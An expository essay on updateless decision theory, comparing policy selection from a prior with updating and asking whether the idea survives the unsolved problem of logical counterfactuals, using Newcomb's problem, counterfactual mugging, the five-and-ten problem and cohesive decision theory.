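# Whether updatelessness outlives the unsolved problem of logical counterfactuals

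## Acting on a plan made before the facts are known

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose under uncertainty. It usually advises the agent to update its beliefs on what it has learned, then take the act that looks best by those beliefs. An updateless agent instead works out which plan looked best before it learned anything, and carries out its part of that plan even when its updated beliefs favour a different act.

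Updatelessness took its present form in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Vladimir Nesov's puzzle about a coin toss, counterfactual mugging, to 19 March and Wei Dai's proposal for a new decision theory, later named updateless decision theory (UDT), to 13 August. The idea of choosing by whole plans is older. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces it to David Gauthier's work of 1994. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduced a close relative of UDT, functional decision theory (FDT). Both theories rely on claims about what would follow if a fixed computation gave a different output than it does, and nobody yet has a satisfactory general method for evaluating such claims. Whether updatelessness can do without one depends a good deal on how it is defined.

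### Two rules for choosing

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it makes an observation. For a fair die, the prior gives each face a probability of one sixth. Updating replaces the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. If the agent learns that the number rolled is even, it rules out 1, 3 and 5 and raises the probabilities of 2, 4 and 6 to one third each. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) similarly describe Bayesian reasoning as starting with a large collection of possible environments and ruling out those inconsistent with the facts.

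A policy is a complete rule that says which action to take after each possible observation, such as "bet on six if you hear 'even', and stay out if you hear 'odd'". Acts and policies can both have an expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Write P for the prior, x for the observation, w for a world (one complete way that things might stand before the agent's choice enters) and U for the utility that results. The two rules are then:

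| Rule | What the agent ranks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Update, then choose | each act a, after observing x | sum over worlds w of P(w given x) × U(w, a) |
| Choose a policy | each policy π, before observing anything | sum over worlds w of P(w) × U(w, π) |

Under the policy rule, the agent finds the policy with the highest score and then, on observing x, does what that policy prescribes for x. Decision theorists call this policy selection and call the highest-scoring policy ex ante optimal. Dai's first version of UDT scored individual actions, but the later UDT1.1 ranks whole policies.

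Most of the time the rules agree. They do so when the payoff in each world depends only on what the agent does in that world. If we group the worlds by the agent's observation x, the policy score is a sum of blocks, one for each x. Each block equals P(x) times the score that the updating rule gives to the act prescribed at x. Since P(x) is fixed and positive, the best policy prescribes the best act in every block. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. An algorithm must state the probability of red before each draw, and its answers are scored by a logarithmic rule. If it looks for the outputs that do best over all possible orders of drawing, it states 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. These are the Bayesian answers, though the algorithm never explicitly updates.

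Choosing a policy by the prior and updating before choosing an act can lead to different acts when what the agent would do after one observation affects what happens to it after another. Even then, the policy rule cannot have lower expected utility under the prior, because "update, then take the best act" is itself one of the policies it considers. This argument, which Soares and Fallenstein also make, evaluates policies by the prior, and an opponent of updatelessness need not accept that standard.

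### Newcomb's problem

The usual way to make a payoff depend on more than the act is to add a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, you face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if, and only if, she predicted that you would take only that box.

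Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by what they are evidence for. Taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. Your choice cannot change the contents now, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, whatever the chance that the box is full. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reports that decades of debate have produced no consensus on which theory is right. Functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of the agent's decision procedure would have the best results. The predictor's forecast depends on that same procedure, so FDT takes one box.

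This version doesn't distinguish updating from updatelessness, because you learn nothing about the contents before you choose. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a variant in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the large one only if she predicts that you will leave the $1,000 on seeing it full. If the million is there, CDT and EDT agents now both take everything, because they can already see what the boxes contain. An FDT agent still leaves the $1,000, because an agent with that policy nearly always finds the large box full.

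### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, someone who leaves the $1,000 behind gets a million. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which someone who gives up money gets nothing in return. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, provided that you would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega explains all this only after the toss, when it also tells you that the coin landed tails. You must then decide whether to pay.

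| Policy | Tails | Heads | Value by the prior | Value once you know it is tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The prior value of paying is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950. After updating, heads has probability zero and only the loss is left. The policy rule therefore says pay and the updating rule says refuse. (Dai's version swaps heads and tails, which makes no difference to the sum.)

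Nesov ruled out the ordinary reasons to pay. The deal is unique, so no reputation is at stake. You could not have bound yourself beforehand, because you had not heard of the game. He also stipulates that the coin was deterministic and falls the same way in nearly every branch of a many-worlds universe, so hardly any version of you collects the $10,000. According to LessWrong's page on the problem, people generally agree that you should commit yourself in advance if you can, and disagree only about what to do if you did not. The same page calls this a mixed-upside case, because the policy benefits a different possible self from the one who pays.

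CDT and EDT both refuse to pay once Omega has asked, though both would have wanted to commit to paying earlier. *Updateless Decision Theory*, by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, describes this as dynamic inconsistency. The two theories change their advice at different times. If Omega predicts by scanning you and running the copy, CDT favours committing to pay only before the scan, since a later commitment cannot causally affect the copy. EDT usually favours committing until you learn how the coin fell. However, an agent that gives some probability to being the copy inside Omega's simulation can end up paying even though it updates. Those who want a decision rule to be reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent using it would choose to keep it if it could replace it, see these reversals as a fault in CDT and EDT.

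The policy rule depends on the whole prior, including its odd parts. A commenter under Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior chance of meeting No-mega, and 1 − p that of meeting Omega. Paying is the better policy only if $4,950 × (1 − p) exceeds $10,000 × p, which holds for p below about one third. Another commenter asked why anyone would go on using an old prior after Omega has turned up. Nobody in this dispute contests the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether the probabilities held before the toss or those held after it should guide the act.

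The same structure can arise without a being like Omega, as in a card game from Demski and Garrabrant. Alice draws a high or a low card, each equally likely, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own payoffs reward an honest estimate, and he reasons well about Alice. If she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents if Bob says one half. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high, and she then loses a dollar. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing costs 25. If Alice updates on seeing a low card, she will show it, which also lets Bob infer when her card is high.

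### Supposing that a computation had come out differently

Each of these calculations assumes that a different choice would have been predicted differently. The ordinary counterfactual "if the coin had landed heads" describes a way the world could consistently have been. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a fixed computation gave a different output than it does. For example, the sum of 6288 and 1048 is 7336, and we can ask what a working calculator in Tokyo would display if the sum were 7337. The intuitive answer is 7337, but no consistent world fits the supposition, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.

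A theory that treats the agent as a computation raises such questions immediately. In Dai's proposal, the agent is a program S that receives an input X and compares the consequences of returning Y with those of returning Z. In the mugging, whether S returns "pay" or "refuse" is as much a mathematical fact as the sum is. Omega predicts the output by examining S or running something equivalent to it. To compare the two options, the agent therefore has to suppose that S returns an output it does not in fact return, and work out what Omega would then have predicted. Conditional probabilities do not help an agent that already knows what it will do, because the other act has probability zero and, as Demski and Garrabrant note, the calculation requires dividing zero by zero.

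Dai handed the job to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" whose workings he left open. One can see where it sits in McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, who writes the value of a policy f as

EU(f) = sum over histories E of M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability that the programs the agent cares about would run as E if the agent were to implement f. Everything in the formula is ordinary expected utility except M, and M is where the missing account would go. FDT has the same hole in a different place. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that someone supplies a graph of the logical dependencies, and they call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

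Some uses of updatelessness may not need M filled in. The calculations for the mugging worked without it because the problem specifies how Omega's payments depend on your policy. Demski and Garrabrant observe that whoever poses a decision problem views it from outside and has already separated the agent from the world, so that different agents can be substituted. An agent inside the world has nobody to make that separation for it.

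A separate difficulty is deciding which facts the agent should set aside. Empirical updatelessness is updatelessness about facts learned by observation, such as how a coin landed. Logical updatelessness extends this to facts learned by calculation. In the variant that LessWrong calls logical counterfactual mugging, Omega replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi, with odd for heads and even for tails. A standard Bayesian prior gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so if the digit is even, paying was worth −$100 from the start. An agent that has not yet done the calculation might reasonably give odd and even probability one half each, which makes paying worth $4,950 again. A logically updateless agent therefore needs probabilities for mathematical statements it has not worked out, and a way to decide which stage of its own ignorance counts as the prior. In a comment on cousin_it's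 *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), Dai remarked thirteen years later that UDT1.1 is not updateless about logical facts, and that how to be so without running into other trouble is an open problem.

### Senses in which the idea could last

An idea can outlive its original theory as a definition that others can use. For updatelessness, this would mean that people could apply the policy rule to a new problem and agree on what it recommends, whether or not they accepted the recommendation. A related kind of borrowing already happens in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which presents a framework for agents that model themselves as part of the universe they predict. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls logical counterfactuals FDT's "most problematic element" and claims to capture some of FDT's core intuitions without them. Its agents are uncertain which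 program they are running, and act as if their choice decided which universe they inhabit. However, the framework is essentially a form of EDT that ranks single acts, so it is better evidence that FDT's treatment of self-prediction will last than that updatelessness will.

A stronger claim is that updatelessness lasts as a norm of rational choice, so that a person whom Omega has asked for $100 ought to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares defend norms of this type by arguing that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is rational to behave as though you had, and that agents who do so get more of what they want. They name Burgess and Joyce among the causal decision theorists who reply that rational advice may change over time and that this is not a defect.

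Updatelessness could also last as a method for finding strategies or proving theorems that people keep using because it works. Its success as a method would settle little about whether it is correct as a norm. Someone can compute Alice's best policy in the card game, recommend it to her before the deal, and still hold that a person facing Omega after the coin lands tails should keep the money.

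## The view that choosing policies from the prior will last

The case for expecting updatelessness to last starts from the point that any rule for choosing acts, including "update, then take the best act", amounts to one of the available policies. That policy assigns to each possible observation the act the rule would return, so an agent who applies the rule behaves exactly like one who follows the policy. Under a fixed prior and a fixed model that gives the utility U(w, π) of each policy π in each world w, no updating rule can therefore beat the ex ante optimum.

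This argument depends very little on where the model comes from. U(w, π) might come from a causal graph, conditional probabilities, or the written rules of a game. In each case, policy selection does at least as well under that model as updating does. Without a theory of logical counterfactuals, we may lack a model for some problems, but the guarantee holds wherever we have a model.

The argument requires that outcomes depend on what the agent does, not on how it decided. If Omega fined everyone who reasoned by policy, an agent that updated and happened to perform the same acts would do better. The agent must also be able to carry out the policy it picks.

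### When updating gives the same answer

The two rules agree when the payoff in each world depends only on what the agent does in that world, and what the agent observes there is the same whatever its policy. Most everyday choices are like this. If you check the forecast before packing an umbrella, your comfort on a dry day does not depend on what you would have packed on a wet one. The algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory* takes advantage of this without updating. When it receives an input X, it can ignore any program that never calls it with X and is logically independent of its output, without setting that program's probability to zero.

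Counterfactual mugging violates the condition on payoffs, because what you receive on heads depends on what you would do on tails. But the two rules can still agree. If Omega's prize were R dollars instead of $10,000, paying would be worth 0.5 × R − $50 by the prior, which is positive only if R is more than $100. With a prize of $60, you would refuse under both rules.

The condition on observations fails when the agent's policy affects what it observes. Soares and Fallenstein's example is counterfactual blackmail. A researcher who can predict an AI trading agent perfectly from its source code has written a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once the researcher deploys it, the agent can stop it only by paying $100 million within a day. The researcher is very risk-averse and deploys the virus only if confident that the agent will pay.

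| Policy on finding the virus | Does the researcher deploy it? | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Yes | −$100 million |
| Refuse | No | $0 |

A CDT agent that finds the virus pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. An agent that uses policy selection would refuse to pay, so it never receives the demand. Soares and Fallenstein grant that it may seem strange for an agent not to condition on what it has just observed. They suggest thinking of it as an agent that can't tell whether it is really observing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction.

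### What an updating agent would turn itself into

Defenders of updatelessness offer an argument from reflective consistency to opponents who reject the prior as a standard once the facts are in. The argument uses the opponents' own rule. An updating agent that hears about Omega's deal before the toss wants to become one that pays, and should be willing to give up almost $4,950 to make the change. *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a simple way to do it. The agent signs a contract with a third party under which it loses $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and it refuses. If the coin then lands tails, the agent still updates, but it will pay the $100 to avoid losing $1,000.

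An agent that follows the updating rule would therefore choose to replace it, judging by that same rule. An agent that follows the policy rule would keep it in this case, though nobody has proved that an updateless agent would always do so. abramdemski and JoshuaFox add that a dynamically inconsistent AI system has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. That is a reason to build in the right rule from the start.

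A commenter under Dai's post reached a similar rule from the designer's perspective. With enough time and computing power, a program's creator could write a giant lookup table with the best output for every input. The program should return whatever that table would contain for the input it has received. In the mugging, the entry is "give $100", because that output had the highest expected utility for the creator when they wrote the program. Another commenter suggested calling this "pass the buck" decision theory.

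However, an updating agent that rewrites itself does not necessarily become fully updateless. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a CDT agent about to face an exact copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Before the copying, the agent can see that turning itself into a cooperator will also change the copy, so it does this and gets 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance, it will regard the copy's choice as causally independent of its own, see no reason to change, and defect. In general, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time t will adopt the policies that look best by the causal counterfactuals available at t. It then does well against predictors who examine it after t, but no better than before against those who examined it earlier.

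In their "retro blackmail" problem, the blackmailer copied the agent's original source code before the agent could modify itself. According to CDT, nothing the agent does now can affect how that copy behaves. If the agent is sure that the copy would leave itself unmodified and pay, it expects the virus to arrive either way. Modifying itself to refuse would then lose it $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent would pay $49 million to prevent the modification.

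This weakens the argument from reflective consistency as a case for updatelessness about everything, but the argument still gives a CDT agent a reason, by CDT's own standards, to choose policies for future situations.

### Two copies who must choose differently

Dai's original theory, now called UDT1, was updateless but did not rank whole policies. In McAllister's notation, when UDT1 receives an input X it gives each possible output Y the score

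EU_X(Y) = sum over histories E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs it cares about would run as E if it returned Y on input X. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would produce the best overall policy. He later found a counterexample, which *Functional Side Effects* retells. Two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2. Without communicating, each must choose A or B, and each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

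To compare A with B, the copy with number 1 has to estimate what the other copy will do. If it thinks the other copy is equally likely to choose either, both options are worth $5. If it expects the other copy to match its choice, both are worth nothing. The options tie either way, so the program needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order. The copy with number 2 reasons the same way, so under that rule both choose A and neither gets anything.

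UDT1.1 puts the input aside, ranks the complete mappings from inputs to outputs, and only then looks up its own input. Here there are four:

| Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings tie for best, but the tie is harmless because both copies run the same program, so they search the list in the same order and choose the same mapping. If they choose the one in the second row, one copy returns A and the other returns B.

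UDT1 could also win if its mathematical intuition happened to favour A on input 1 and B on input 2, but then whoever supplied the intuition would already have solved the coordination problem. *Functional Side Effects* instead attributes UDT1's failure to considering only the computation's outputs and ignoring its side effects, and expresses a preference for UDT1 over the fix.

The example shows that an agent can decline to update and still fall short of the ex ante optimum. UDT1, like any other rule, amounts to a policy, and in this problem that policy is the first row of the table. The guarantee of reaching the optimum applies to agents that choose among whole policies, which can take a lot of computation. With two acts and twenty possible observations, there are 2^20 policies, more than a million. Defenders of the policy rule don't consider this an objection to it as a standard. Soares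 and Fallenstein accept that nobody could run an idealized decision procedure, but they want one in order to say exactly what a good decision is.

### Cohesive decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein present UDT as a combination of two separate insights. The first is policy selection, and the second is that an agent should evaluate what would follow if its decision algorithm had a different output, rather than if only its physical act were different. UDT1 uses the second insight without the first. An agent can also select policies without the second insight, by ranking them with ordinary causal counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein observe that such an agent refuses counterfactual blackmail but still pays in retro blackmail, which is why they think UDT needs both insights.

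The philosopher Christopher Meacham worked out a theory of this separable kind in a journal article, *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). He was responding to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had discussed agents unable to bind themselves to a plan. Meacham dated an earlier draft 20 May 2009, almost three months before Dai's post, so his interest in the subject did not come from LessWrong.

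Satan's Apple is one of the disputed cases. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and offers them to Eve at shorter and shorter intervals, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units of utility. Taking any given piece leaves her better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she could take the first hundred pieces and stop.

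Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blamed Eve's disaster on her inability to bind herself, not on standard decision theory. Meacham replies that a version in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, and that a rule's good performance in that version does not excuse its poor performance in the original. The excuse would work if every rule led agents like Eve to disaster, but Meacham constructs one that does not.

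He calls it cohesive decision theory. A "comprehensive strategy" is a function that takes an agent's current credences (her degrees of belief), her utilities and her available acts, and returns one of the acts. The agent ranks these strategies by

CoEU(CS) = sum over worlds w of ic(w : CS) × iu(w),

where ic stands for her initial credences and iu for her initial utilities. She then performs the act that the best strategy picks out for her present situation. Meacham points out that this is the act she would have bound herself to, had she been able. What she has learned still matters, because strategies take her current credences as an input. It has no influence on which strategy counts as best.

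The formula is the same as UDT1.1's, except that ic(w : CS) replaces M. Philosophers already had ways to define this term. The theory is evidential if ic(w : CS) is the probability of w conditional on the agent following the strategy, and causal if it is the probability that CDT would use. Neither version needs a mathematical intuition or a claim about what a program would output. This is good evidence that one can state updatelessness precisely without logical counterfactuals.

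A baseball case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius illustrates the evidential version. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. An EDT agent backs the Red Sox every time, because she prefers winning $2 to winning $1 if told she will win, and losing $1 to losing $2 if told she will lose. She can expect to lose $7 in total. If she could bind herself before hearing any predictions, she would back the Yankees throughout and expect to gain $7. Cohesive decision theory tells agents to bet this way even when they cannot bind themselves.

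Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by her initial credences when she now has better ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by current credences, the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. If the question is why we should believe the theory, he says it is justified to the extent that its verdicts are intuitively correct. A critic who finds it obvious that one should keep the $100 can use the same test against the theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* instead treats following the old plan as cooperation with one's past self, and places that consideration outside decision theory.

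Meacham also has to say which credences count as initial. Using an agent's first credences seems arbitrary, so he prefers "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. In a second version of the theory, the agent uses her current utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been, so the advice depends only on her present state of mind, as in standard decision theory.

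Meacham does not claim that his theory is correct. He offers it mainly as a counterexample, develops much of it in a footnote, and allows that some form of standard decision theory may still be the most plausible. He also notes that some of his theory's verdicts may be hard to accept. For example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and stay sober, so cohesive decision theory recommends going, even though she will probably drink. The theory's ranking of strategies, like the guarantee for policy selection, assumes that the agent will follow through.

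Meacham notes that even a CDT agent who can bind herself will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made the prediction before she was born. The causal version copies this agent's commitments, so it should also take both boxes, for the same reason that a CDT agent gives in to retro blackmail. The evidential version seems to avoid this problem, because following a strategy is evidence about what the predictor foresaw.

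## The view that updatelessness is unfinished without logical counterfactuals

The guarantee for policy selection assumes that U(w, π), the utility of each policy in each world, is already given. Critics reply that finding this number is the hard part, and that choosing policies instead of acts only postpones it. In counterfactual mugging, nobody derives Omega's response to each policy from a description of Omega. cousin_it writes that your decision affects both the heads world and the tails world "by assumption".

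To work this out for itself, an agent whose program S returns "refuse" would have to ask what Omega would have predicted if S had returned "pay".

Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent that tries to avoid asking what would follow if its decision function behaved differently. Instead, it goes through a list of functions, works out how well it would do if it used each one, and imitates the best. But the predictor studied d, the function the agent actually uses. To get Newcomb's problem right, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicted d made predictions that fit the other function instead, so it is again asking what would follow if d behaved differently. A policy is also a function, from observations to acts, so an agent that ranks policies faces the same question.

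The best-known philosophical account of counterfactuals, David Lewis's, doesn't answer it. Lewis counts "if A were so, B would be so" as true when B holds in the worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A holds in no world, every claim that begins "if A were so" is true. So if S cannot return "pay", then "if S returned 'pay', Omega would have paid me" is true, but so is "if S returned 'pay', Omega would have given me nothing". Philosophers call claims with impossible suppositions counterpossibles and are still working on logics for them, such as the one in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

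Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, illustrate the difficulty with the open question of whether P = NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. We can describe how internet encryption would fail if P = NP, and the description would still seem right after someone proved that P and NP differ. In classical logic, however, it would then be no better than any other description of what would happen if P = NP.

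### Taking $5 instead of $10

An agent can go wrong in this way even when nobody is predicting it. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent A and the universe U as programs that can refer to each other's code. U returns 5 if A returns 5, and 10 if A returns 10. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form

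"if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y",

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. It looks as though no such proof should exist, but if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0". The argument goes as follows:

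1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent eventually finds it and, since 5 is greater than 0, returns 5.
2. U then returns 5, so the part of P about returning 5 is true. The part about returning 10 is true as well, because A does not return 10 and a false statement implies anything.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's proof system can establish this, because it follows from the code of the two programs.
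4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

P is true, so the agent makes no logical mistake. But P is true only because the agent takes the $5, so it is useless as a reason to take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P spurious. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent finds this proof through a long search.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is only 95% sure it faces this problem can go through the same reasoning within that 95%. This is their reply to the objection that real agents are never certain what they will do. Uncertainty can also produce strange counterfactuals. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster, because it would be insane in that case, so it keeps going left.

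Another remedy is to make the agent try each act with some small probability and learn from the results. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to experiment, or it could treat experiments as a separate case. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. She might gain from an occasional random theft, because the interviewer can't foresee it, but she wouldn't get the job if she stole habitually. Her experiments only show her the results of occasional theft, so she can't use them to score a policy of stealing.

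A third approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and presents two logics that avoid Löb's theorem. A logic of this kind might block the spurious proof, but the agent would still need a correct account of what would happen if it took the $10.

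Demski and Garrabrant argue that people make decisions by a process nobody yet knows how to write down. People take $10 over $5 without trouble, even if they think "I'd have to be blind" when they imagine taking the $5. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect future machines to be stuck taking the $5.

### A better search for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that avoids this trap. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and adopts the first policy it finds that it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, leads to the outcome it is considering.

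In the five-and-ten problem, this agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions brings $10. A proof that taking the $5 brings $10 could exist only if arithmetic could prove that the agent does not take the $5. But an agent that found such a proof would take the $5, and arithmetic would have proved something false. If arithmetic is sound, then, no such proof exists, and the agent finds the proof that taking the $10 brings $10 and takes it. Soares and Fallenstein credit the general argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. They also show that this agent refuses to pay in retro blackmail, where the blackmailer has a copy of its original code.

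The method needs an imaginary device that can determine whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept such a device in an idealized procedure. They worry more that the method works only where the right proofs exist. There may be none if chance affects the outcome, or if other agents are themselves searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

The method also fails when used to evaluate a different agent. Consider a program that always returns "Low", in a setting where High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. One can prove in arithmetic that the program never returns "Med", and therefore that if it returned "Med", it would get 3. If the search tries Med before High, it picks Med as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent, and doubt that logical implication is the right way to understand "what would happen if".

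An updateless agent usually has to weigh outcomes by their probabilities, as in the mugging. It could replace proofs with probabilities conditional on following each policy, but an agent that knows which policy it will follow would again divide by zero when conditioning on the others.

### Intervening on the decision procedure

FDT uses a graph instead of a search for proofs. CDT can use one too, in a form developed by Judea Pearl, with arrows that run from causes to effects. To find out what would happen if the agent took act a, we set the node for its act to a, ignore whatever normally determines that node, and recalculate everything downstream. The rest of the graph stays as it was. FDT does the same with a node for the output of the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares write

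FDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)],

where P is the agent's probabilities, G is the graph, x is what it has observed, V is utility and "do" is the operation just described. The observation x is part of the node's name. An FDT agent that observes something different therefore intervenes on a different node, where a CDT agent would update its probabilities.

One of their examples resembles counterfactual blackmail, except that the blackmailer sometimes predicts wrongly. An agent that receives her letter must pay $1,000 or lose $1,000,000. Suppose there is a 0.0009 chance that she wrongly expects payment from an agent who would refuse. If the agent sets the node for "what I do on receiving the letter" to "pay", it loses $1,000. If it sets the node to "refuse", it loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. It therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.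 If she made this mistake more than one time in a thousand, it would pay.

This calculation relies on an arrow from the agent's node to the blackmailer's prediction. Pearl has explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has done this for logical dependence, and call it perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Soares and Fallenstein say such a method would need to recognise the agent's algorithm when it is disguised or written in another programming language, and to handle an opponent who copies the agent only 80% of the time.

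Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. FDT agents need to answer only a narrow range of such questions, mostly about how others would have predicted them, and people answer these fairly well. However, the twin prime conjecture is unsettled, so the example shows that we can reason about mathematics when we are uncertain, whereas an agent in the five-and-ten problem has to reason about a statement it may already have proved false.

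### Copies that are not quite exact

Even with a graph, FDT may be brittle. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. Two exact copies share a node, so each compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. But suppose two agents both try to follow FDT, and one rounds its probabilities to three decimal places and the other to four. Strictly speaking, they compute different functions, so they have different nodes. When either agent supposes that its own node returns "cooperate", the other's chance of cooperating stays fixed at some p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so both agents defect, even if they are almost sure that their choices will match.

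An agent that treated its own choice as evidence about the other's would cooperate. If the choices match 99% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, and defecting is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02. An FDT agent might also be unsure whether the two choices share a node. Cooperating is better by 1 if they do and worse by 1 if they don't, so it should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that they share one is more than one half.

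A defender of FDT could say that the two agents might approximate hard problems differently but solve an easy one like this exactly, and so share a node for it. Or we could treat the graph as a practical model and draw a single node for programs that are similar enough. Yudkowsky and Soares do something like this with Newcomb's predictor, whose forecast depends on the agent's node but is wrong 1% of the time. But drawing one node for similar programs requires a rule for how similar they must be. Demski and Garrabrant describe the natural idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies and that its control falls off sharply as the correlation weakens, and then ask how this would work.

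Different programs can also cooperate without sharing a node if they can read each other's code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, and the proof uses Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem. Another program, PrudentBot, cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against a program that always cooperates. For these results to hold, the players need each other's source code and enough power to find the proofs. The results show how particular programs behave but don't give a general way to score policies.

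### Wei Dai's list

Dai himself came to doubt whether UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he listed seven problems that had come out of this line of thinking. As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of them, and "most are wide open".

Three of the problems Dai raised concern logical dependence. He asked how to define logical conditionals or counterfactuals, and whether the definitions would lead to reasonable decisions. He also asked how people, who can't read their own source code, should reason about correlations between their decisions and those of others. Finally, he saw no clear way to make an agent updateless about logic, partly because agents might race to commit before others had finished calculating.

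Other problems with UDT would remain even if someone solved logical counterfactuals. People seem to have indexical values, meaning they care about themselves in particular, not only about how the world turns out. UDT's utility function leaves no room for such values, and Dai thought they were not reflectively consistent. Anthropic reasoning is reasoning from the fact that one exists as an observer. UDT treats different approaches to it as different preferences, and Dai asked whether this was right and where the preferences would come from. He added that game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.

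In the remaining problem, a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents meet in random pairs to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, without knowing which kind of agent they face. If one in ten is a CDT agent and the payoffs are those above, a UDT agent that cooperates gets 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, while a CDT agent that defects gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The UDT agents are still right to cooperate by their own standard, since they would all get 1 if they all defected. But the CDT agents have no reason to become more like them. Dai thought this took away a major argument for UDT, since its defenders often say that CDT agents would want to change.

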